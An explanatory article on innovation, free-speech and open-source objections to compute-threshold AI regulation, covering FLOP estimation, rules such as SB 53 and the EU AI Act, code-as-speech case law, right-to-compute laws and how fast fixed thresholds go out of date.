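# Innovation and open-source objections to compute-triggered AI regulation

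## What compute-triggered rules are and who objects to them

A compute-triggered rule is a law or regulation that places duties on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model once training the model takes more than a fixed amount of computation, usually 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the pattern. The European Union followed in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The US federal government has repealed two such rules of its own. Most of these rules require a developer to assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack, to write down how it would prevent one, and to report serious incidents. Investors, AI companies, open-source advocates and some academics have objected to the rules from the start, for reasons that sometimes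 conflict.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts little by little as it processes text. It does this through additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run.

Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate this in *Training Compute Thresholds* with a single chip. An Nvidia A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 chips. Journalists and policy analysts often confuse the total with a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a 2024 report on the dispute, gives the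 American threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", which would require more than 300 billion A100s.

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the 6 in the formula. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four more. The formula applies when every parameter is active for every token. For models that route each token through only part of the network, only the active parameters count.

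Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports the same figure. The model's training compute is therefore nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and less than two-fifths of the usual American threshold of 10^26.

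This calculation is easy only because Meta published both inputs. The public often can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on, although its developer knows. When a developer publishes neither input, outsiders can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and a utilization rate (typically 30–50%, according to Epoch AI), if they know those figures. Otherwise, they infer compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI checked the test-score method against models of known size, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries, and it could not confidently place another 22 models on either side. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, yet *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch AI's data as of May 2026 to say that GPT-4.5 is one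 of three models above 10^26.

People also disagree about which compute to count. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) adds the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, and a recital of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Heim and Koessler would count only the original run. They argue that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote, and that developers repeat it too often to keep re-measuring. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the original run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so counting only that run can miss much of what makes a model capable.

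### Open weights and open source

Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run them on their own hardware. They can also train the weights further on new data to produce a derivative model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers only send it requests.

Open source in the full sense requires more than open weights. For software, the term means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code for any purpose. For AI, it usually also covers the training code and enough information about the training data for others to build a comparable model. Meta released the Llama weights under its own licence and did not release the training text. People on all sides of this dispute say "open source" when they mean open weights. Most of the arguments concern the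 weights, because a developer loses control of a model when it releases them, whether or not it also releases the data.

### The main rules and proposals

| Rule | Year | Number (FLOP) | Added money test | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 2023 | 10^26 | None | Notify the government; share safety test results | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 10^25 | None | Evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; report incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
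| California SB 1047 | 2024 | 10^26 | Over $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol; ability to shut the model down; audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 2025 | 10^26 | None | Licence to export the weights of closed models | Repeal announced May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue, for the fuller duties | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
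| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue, for the fuller duties | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027 |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | 2026 | 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in research spending | Test for four catastrophic risks; outside evaluation | Proposal only |

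The European threshold creates a rebuttable presumption of systemic risk. A developer above it may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below it as a systemic risk (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026, *Beyond FLOPs*). The 2023 order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In California, any developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

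Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement does not take effect until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The last row describes the framework that Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published in June. A draft bill by the company leaked in October, and after safety advocates criticized it, Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

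### Why legislators chose compute

Compute appealed to legislators because a developer can calculate it easily, even before training begins, whereas test results are available only after training and user numbers only after release. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold excludes most startups and university laboratories. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate from an Anthropic co-founder. Similar reasoning appears in SB 53, which directs a state agency that reviews the definitions each year to consider how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

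Compute is linked to danger through scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink as training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more potential for harm. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these steps is loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that it works as a first filter for identifying the few models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations of those models should then determine what their developers must do.

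### Who objects

The objections come from several groups:

- Venture investors, above all Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen of the firm Andreessen Horowitz, hold that a compute threshold regulates mathematics, or in Horowitz's words "how much math you're allowed to do".
- Technology trade groups such as Chamber of Progress, along with some computer scientists, call the number arbitrary, because nothing in particular happens to a model's dangerousness at 10^26 operations.
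- Some critics add that training a large model is no evidence of carelessness, so a law that attaches burdens to size treats scale as a sign of fault.
- Open-source advocates argue that duties which presuppose control over a model, such as the duty to be able to shut it down, discourage developers from releasing weights at all.
- Startups and their backers expect compliance costs to fall on small firms and to protect the large ones, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a related complaint about Anthropic's draft bill, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces: a line at 10^25 would in time take in most of Silicon Valley.
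- Academic and public-interest researchers, many of whom want more oversight of AI, object that the number directs attention away from smaller or more widely used systems that do more harm.
- The Trump administration regards burdensome AI regulation, by the states in particular, as a handicap in competition with China.

These groups overlap. Sara Hooker led the research non-profit of the AI company Cohere when she published one of the most cited academic critiques in 2024. Yacine Jernite leads policy research at Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. He told ABC News that the metric had emerged in "good faith" but was already growing obsolete. These affiliations don't make their arguments wrong, and academics without such ties have raised some of the same points.

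### Objecting to the duty and objecting to the trigger

Some of these people think the law should not require AI developers to do such things at all. Others accept that some developers should have these duties but think training compute picks out the wrong ones. One can distinguish the two positions by imagining the same law with a different trigger, such as a test of whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. Someone who would still object to that law objects to the duties themselves, rather than to compute as the trigger.

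Critics who call the threshold arbitrary are objecting to the trigger, as are those who say a fixed number goes out of date. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the second complaint from the debate over SB 1047, where critics expected the threshold to end up covering routine models while missing smaller ones trained by more efficient methods. The open-weight objection is mostly about the duty. A developer that cannot shut down copies of its model on other people's computers has the same problem whether the law covers it because of compute, revenue or a dangerous test result. The slogan about mathematics can be read as an objection to the trigger or to the duty, which may be part of its appeal. Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model of 10^26 FLOP. That is a fair point against banning models of that size, but a much weaker one against requiring developers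 to publish a safety framework before release.

The two kinds of objection support different remedies. If compute is a poor trigger, that is a reason to replace it or add a second test. Colorado's AI act of 2024 applies to systems of any size that help make consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and a Michigan bill's only trigger is the money a developer spends on computing. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, directs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that backed SB 1047. He relied on this distinction in replying to critics when he told ABC News that there is "a legitimate criticism" of what the thresholds capture, but that it is a poor argument for doing nothing.

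Supporters of the rules have conceded much of the case against the trigger. Heim and Koessler want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures, and Anthropic's proposal allows that a capability threshold may make sense later. Critics have made concessions too. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think FLOP counts are a bad measure of risk, but they accept that a law covering only certain models needs clear criteria, and they warn that the uncertainty of a multi-part qualitative test would discourage innovation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

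The two questions are linked, though, because a bad trigger matters more when the duty is heavier. If a harmless model crosses the threshold and its developer only has to publish a document, the mistake does little harm, but under a law that requires audits and a shutdown capability, the same mistake could decide whether the developer releases the model. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend pairing cruder measures with less costly requirements, and stricter requirements with higher thresholds. A heavier duty also gives developers more reason to avoid the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will stop training just short of it and release models that are more error-prone than they needed to be. That would be a defect of the trigger, but developers would have little reason to do this if the duty were light.

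## The objection that a compute threshold regulates mathematics

The complaint that compute thresholds regulate mathematics spread in the summer of 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047 and Horowitz was attacking limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". Andreessen said his own alarm came from meetings with Biden administration officials that May. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and said they played a key part in his decision to endorse Donald Trump.

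Andreessen told the story in a December 2024 Free Press podcast, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He recalled objecting that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public. Officials, he said, answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. Horowitz gave a similar version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, February 2026). He recalled telling a White House official that anyone who regulates models is "just regulating math", and said the official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s.

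Both accounts come from the investors' side, and Horowitz did not name the official. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings. If an official did say this, he was claiming a power that goes well beyond any compute threshold. Biden's order required notice and test results but classified nothing. Classification would also raise a constitutional problem. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US law could constrain dangerous AI, concludes that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it happens. US courts rarely uphold such bans.

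People who use the slogan may mean that the law should not regulate arithmetic, that the Constitution protects code and weights as speech, or that everyone has a right to own and use computers. These arguments rely on different premises and succeed or fail for different reasons.

### Training as arithmetic

The simplest version of the objection is that training a model consists only of arithmetic, and the law should not regulate arithmetic. The first claim is uncontroversial. Aguirre, who supports thresholds, told ABC News that most of what these systems do is "just multiplying big tables of numbers together".

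The second premise is plausible if "arithmetic" means the truths and methods of mathematics, which no legislature should forbid anyone to learn, teach or publish. A training run above 10^26 FLOP, by contrast, occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, costs tens of millions of dollars, and produces a model that the developer can sell or give away. Someone can believe that everyone is free to multiply matrices and still think that such a run may carry duties.

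The premise would also exempt many things that few people want to leave unregulated. Encryption software multiplies very large numbers, and the US government controlled its export for decades. It later relaxed those controls, but no court ever held that the law cannot regulate arithmetic. Programs that simulate a nuclear explosion solve equations, and governments restrict them. Automated trading systems compare numbers and send orders, and US securities rules require brokers to run risk checks on those orders before they reach an exchange. A defender of the argument could reject all of these rules or explain what makes AI training different. Any such difference has to do with what the arithmetic produces, so the objection would no longer depend on AI training being mathematics.

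Horowitz's better version of the objection concerns quantity. In the 2026 interview he said that a government that regulates models is either outlawing parts of mathematics or telling people they "can't do enough math". The second description would fit a cap on training compute, but none of the laws and proposals described above contains one. A developer may train a model at 10^27 FLOP in California as long as it publishes the required documents and reports incidents. SB 1047 would have imposed heavier conditions, but it too set no maximum. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Andreessen Horowitz in a 2024 letter that the threshold was "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that were known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. On that view, the threshold mainly serves to exempt most developers from the law.

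Horowitz also suspects that secrecy slowed fundamental physics after the 1940s, though he says he doesn't know what the government classified. He adds that the Soviet Union obtained the bomb's design anyway. These are reasons to worry about classification, but they are weak objections to laws like SB 53, which make developers publish more about their work than they otherwise would. That leaves the arithmetic argument's more general advice to regulate harmful uses and leave the technology alone, which depends on views about fault rather than on mathematics.

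### What the encryption cases decided

The constitutional argument is more serious. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects computer code as speech.
2. A model's weights are a kind of code.
3. A law that burdens the training or release of models therefore burdens speech.
4. The government cannot justify that burden.

The first premise comes from the encryption dispute of the 1990s, which critics of AI regulation often cite as a precedent. In the summer of 2024, an opinion piece from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) urged the government not to refight "the battles of the 1990s". Strange Loop Canon's *LLMs breach a threshold*, an essay from the same summer, draws the parallel in more detail. In the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and customs officials investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years before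 dropping the case without charges. The government also restricted exports of computers that could perform more than a billion operations per second. By 2000 that rule covered an ordinary Apple desktop, the Power Mac G4, and Steve Jobs used this in his marketing.

The hardware rule shows the risk of fixed numerical thresholds. It is a weaker precedent on speech, because the speech cases arose from the encryption controls, which, unlike today's AI laws, required a programmer to get a government licence before publishing.

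Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the program and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour. It held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel gave no opinion on object code, the form that a computer executes. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, after which the government settled and let Bernstein publish (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The most famous "code is speech" ruling therefore has no legal force,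 although other courts still cite its reasoning.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged the same controls because he wanted to post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that the government may regulate what code does if the rule passes intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important interest without restricting more speech than it needs to. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the controls passed. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit treated even object code as speech when one programmer sends it to another. It then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

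None of these courts held that code is immune from regulation. The Third Circuit went further in the government's favour in February 2026. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed people digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, and the company Defense Distributed argued that all code is speech. Krause (2026), writing for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected that claim. Under the ruling, the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and a person who invokes it must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. *Junger* had compared source code to a musical score. Krause answered that code, unlike a score, can perform a task merely because someone has written it. The opinion requires judges to consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what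 purpose, and what the code communicates.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or what they expressed. Bloomberg Law nonetheless read the decision as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection for code that judges find expressive enough (*Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The Court directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, 2026). If the Court takes the case, its answer could strengthen or remove the first premise of the argument.

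### Whether weights are speech

None of these cases concerned model weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that weights are unprotected because they mainly serve to make a machine run. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but even an expert can't read billions of parameters that way. He also thinks the court's reasoning in *Junger*, that source code is protected because it conveys ideas about programming, was too broad. He quotes another law professor, Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain how a padlock works may be to hand someone the padlock, so by the court's reasoning padlocks would be speech too.

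Digital-rights groups disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told the Commerce Department that the government may need to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. It also led a comment with Mozilla warning that courts might find that export controls on weights hinder scientific dialogue. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues more broadly that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models. Mark and Scher, who take a middle position, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

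Under the Third Circuit's test, whether model weights count as speech may depend on who sues. A company that releases weights so that customers can run a chatbot would have trouble showing that the numbers communicate an idea. A researcher who releases a model so that colleagues can study its internal workings would have a better case, since the weights are then part of a scientific exchange. Rozenshtein allows two further exceptions. A ban on distributing weights might infringe the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would infringe players' rights. Someone might also release weights to protest regulation, and the government would then have to pass a test much like intermediate scrutiny.

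The standard of review would depend on the duty imposed and on whether weights are speech. If weights are not speech, a restriction on their release needs only a rational basis, which is easy to show. If weights are speech, a rule that applies regardless of a model's content would probably face intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger* and *Corley*. A licence requirement would be harder to defend, because it lets an official block publication in advance. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 required export licences above 10^26 FLOP, but only for closed weights, so it avoided the conflict with publication that Bernstein's case raised.

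The compute number itself does little to help the challenger. It counts a developer's instructions to its own machines, and the Second Circuit said in *Corley* that communication of that kind is "never protected". It also doesn't depend on the content of a model's answers. A law that instead applied to models able to explain how to make a pathogen would depend on that content, so a court might scrutinize it more closely.

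Some commentators now base the speech claim on how people use models. In mid-2026 the lawyer Preston Byrne argued that the user of a language model is both speaker and listener, so rules on its use regulate expression. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger TheZvi doubts that courts will agree, but predicts that if they did, a government that could not control what people did with a powerful model would try to stop developers from training it or the public from obtaining it. A complete victory for the speech argument could therefore lead to stricter limits on training.

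The closest recent counterpart to the encryption controls named specific models instead of setting a compute threshold. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis "novel and uncertain", partly because a customer who sends prompts to a model never receives its weights or code. Legion LegalTech sued, arguing in part that the models were informational materials, which US sanctions law exempts. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes, so no judge ruled on the question.

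### Duties to publish and report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't stop anyone from releasing a model, but their duties to publish and report raise a separate constitutional problem. A government that makes a company publish something is regulating the company's own speech, whether or not weights are speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the tests that a court might apply:

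| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a law that directly advances it and is no broader than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | The law survives |

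The first test of an AI disclosure law came in *X.AI v. Bonta*. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data. It has no compute threshold and applies to any generative AI system "publicly available to Californians" (decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing in its complaint that it compelled speech and forced the company to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026).

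On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. He found that the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare products. He chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He thought it too early to say whether the law demanded more than it needed to, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting a relaxed standard for factual disclosures about products, and the parties were still filing briefs in August.

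Safety frameworks may be harder to defend than summaries of training data. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children and on how they would reduce them. The court objected that the law required businesses "to opine on and mitigate" a risk. A frontier developer does something close to this when it writes down how it assesses the chance of a catastrophe. The same court has struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, as they do about catastrophic AI risk.

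California also has precedents on its side. When the Ninth Circuit blocked a law on social media reports in 2024, it suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing content-moderation policies, and a safety framework is largely a statement of the developer's own policy. In 2019 the court upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, not judgments. By that standard, a duty to report that an incident happened is legally safer than a duty to publish an assessment of future risk.

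A law that covered developers by revenue, or by the results of a dangerous-capability test, would compel the same speech as one with a compute threshold and face the same challenge. If anything, a high compute threshold helps the state under *Central Hudson*, because fewer companies have to publish anything.

### The right to compute

Supporters of a "right to compute" argue that Americans have always been free to own tools and experiment with them, that computers are the modern equivalent, and that the government should therefore need a strong and specific reason to restrict them. This argument doesn't require showing that code is speech. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute say that lawmakers should regulate harmful conduct, not "computational capacity as such", and cite SB 1047 as a step towards infringing the right. They accept that its threshold was meant to reach only the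 largest developers, but fear that it would have made lower thresholds easier to pass later.

The historical premise is too broad. Americans need licences to fly aircraft and to run powerful radio transmitters, and US courts do not ordinarily require a compelling reason for rules on business equipment. Barkley and Chinault's main example, a family whose home server is "too powerful to run without special approval", is also far from any threshold in force. Using 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $70 million, so no family will reach that threshold at home, and running a downloaded model adds nothing to its training compute.

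Because the Constitution does not clearly contain such a right, supporters have turned to state legislatures. Montana's governor signed the first right-to-compute law on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives the right from the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution. Under the act, any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is the language of strict scrutiny. The act's definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

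The act also leaves the government considerable room to regulate. It lists four compelling interests: risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes, and control of nuisances from data centers. The list is open-ended, so a court could add others. The act binds only the state and its local governments and does not affect federal law. It also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy. An earlier version of the bill would have required the ability to shut such systems down.

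Other states have been slow to follow. In Barkley and Chinault's spring 2026 survey, Montana's was the only such law in force, and bills were pending in Ohio and South Carolina. New Hampshire's House killed a constitutional amendment in January 2026 after a committee voted 17–0 against it, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025). An ordinary bill in the state then ended in interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

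Montana's act would not reliably block a compute threshold even in Montana. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could override it by passing a threshold law, unless the state's courts found the same right in the state constitution. The act also covers only government actions that restrict the use of computing. Requiring a licence to train a model would plainly count, but requiring a developer to publish a safety framework probably would not, because the developer could still train and release any model it likes.

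If a court did apply the act to a compute threshold, though, the level of the threshold would matter. Preventing mass casualties would almost certainly be a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over narrow tailoring, meaning how many harmless models the threshold covers and whether another test would cover fewer. The arithmetic and speech arguments, as their advocates have made them so far, don't depend on those questions and would apply equally to a law with a different trigger. Only the right-to-compute version of the objection could make a poor match between compute and danger a legal defect, and only for duties heavy enough to restrict what a developer may do.

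## The objection that the number is arbitrary

A court deciding whether a compute threshold is narrowly tailored would have to ask how well compute tracks danger. Critics who doubt that it does usually call the number arbitrary, and they can mean three things by this:

- Nothing sets a model trained with 10^26 FLOP apart from one trained with 9×10^25.
- A fixed number goes out of date as training methods improve.
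- Compute is the wrong quantity to measure, because it is a poor guide to danger.

The objection that the exact threshold is arbitrary applies to every numerical limit in law, so it needs no evidence about AI. The objections that the threshold will become outdated and that compute is the wrong thing to measure are claims about how AI models improve, so only evidence can settle them.

### Why any line looks arbitrary up close

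Models trained with just under and just over 10^26 FLOP may be almost identical. In one early scaling law for language models, error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Under that law, an 11% increase in compute, from 9×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, would cut error by about half a percent. A safety test would probably not detect such a small difference.

Legislatures set speed limits even though a driver at 66 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 65, because a number lets people know in advance whether they are breaking the rule. Under a rule such as "drive at a reasonable speed", drivers learn what was reasonable only after the police stop them.

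The comparison with speed limits doesn't fully answer the objection. Speeding fines usually rise with the speed, whereas a developer that goes slightly over a compute threshold takes on all the attached duties at once. Traffic engineers can also use crash records to justify a limit of 65 rather than 45, but legislators had nothing comparable for AI. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found that none of the policies with a compute threshold justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. This lack of justification is a better complaint than the one about 9×10^25, because the European and American numbers differ tenfold. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, concede that nobody knows much about the risk at different levels of compute.

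The numbers had a rough rationale. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model had reached the American threshold and only a handful had reached the European one. Legislators had in effect separated models whose abilities people had seen from larger ones that few or none had seen. Wiener gave much the same explanation for the threshold in SB 1047. Hooker calls this precautionary policy and objects that it overlooks the harms of models already in use. The approach seems a defensible way to pick a number without data on the danger, but it ties the number to the models of 2023.

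### Hooker's evidence and Heim and Koessler's reply

Hooker's essay is the fullest early statement of the case against compute thresholds, which she calls "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models had begun to beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored well above Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of results from a public leaderboard for open models and found that, over time, more and more of the models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

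Hooker attributes the change to better methods. Developers learned to remove duplicate and low-quality text from their training data, which makes shorter training runs more effective, and to fine-tune models to follow instructions. They also found ways to improve a model's answers by having it do more computation when it responds, which adds nothing to its training compute. Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so a legislator can't know where to set the threshold. She says larger models do produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, but both effects appear far below 10^25 FLOP.

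Most of the comparisons are of parameters, though, while the laws count operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2×10^23 FLOP under the formula of six operations per parameter per token. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, or 3.8×10^24 FLOP, so the Llama model used about a fifth of Falcon's compute with less than a twentieth of its parameters. BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, or 3.9×10^23 FLOP, so the Llama model used nearly twice BLOOM's compute. The Falcon comparison still supports Hooker's point, but longer training explains part of the apparent success of small models over those trained with more compute.

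Hooker recommends that governments say which risks a threshold is meant to address and specify exactly how to count operations, since vague counting rules leave loopholes. Hooker also recommends replacing the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and using an index that combines several measures instead of relying on compute alone.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges what thresholds are for. On their account, a threshold should be an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. It should help regulators identify models that might cause large-scale harm and make companies spend enough on understanding them. Regulators may require some precautions based on compute alone, but should be able to lift them if evaluations show that the model is harmless.

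Treating the threshold as a screening test is a good answer to the charge that compute is crude. False alarms are acceptable in a screening test because the later examination corrects them, but many misses are not, because nobody examines the models below the threshold. The answer therefore holds only as long as the most dangerous models are above it.

Hooker's 2024 comparisons showed that a lot of compute does not guarantee a capable model, and that the compute needed for a given level of capability was falling. They did not show that a compute threshold fails as a filter. Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, but neither was close to the best models of the time, which were all large. To show that a threshold fails, a critic needs to point to leading models that stay below it when legislators expected such models to cross it.

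### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Whether that happens depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. It puts many AI tests on a single scale to compare models that were never evaluated on the same test.

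If a capability first requires C₀ operations and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it requires

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

With C₀ = 10^26 and g = 6, the requirement is about 1.7×10^25 FLOP after one year. It falls below 10^25 when 6^t exceeds 10, after about 1.29 years (15 months). The result is sensitive to the rate, so the table also shows results for a rate half as fast.

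| Time since the capability first took 10^26 FLOP | FLOP needed at sixfold a year | FLOP needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7×10^25 | 3.3×10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6×10^23 | 3.7×10^24 |
| Time until it takes less than 10^25 | 15 months | 25 months |

At either rate, a model among the largest in the world when Biden signed his order would be a modest project three years later. A legislature that lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 gains between one and two years.

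There are two reasons to treat these figures as rough. First, any estimate of efficiency depends on the model it starts from, so if the first developer to reach a capability used more compute than necessary, later developers will look remarkably efficient. Second, some improvements work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which a technique might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 10^20. Davidson addresses a different question, but the same effect would slow the decline in the lower rows of the table, since a gain measured on the largest runs may shrink as developers try to reproduce the capability with much smaller ones.

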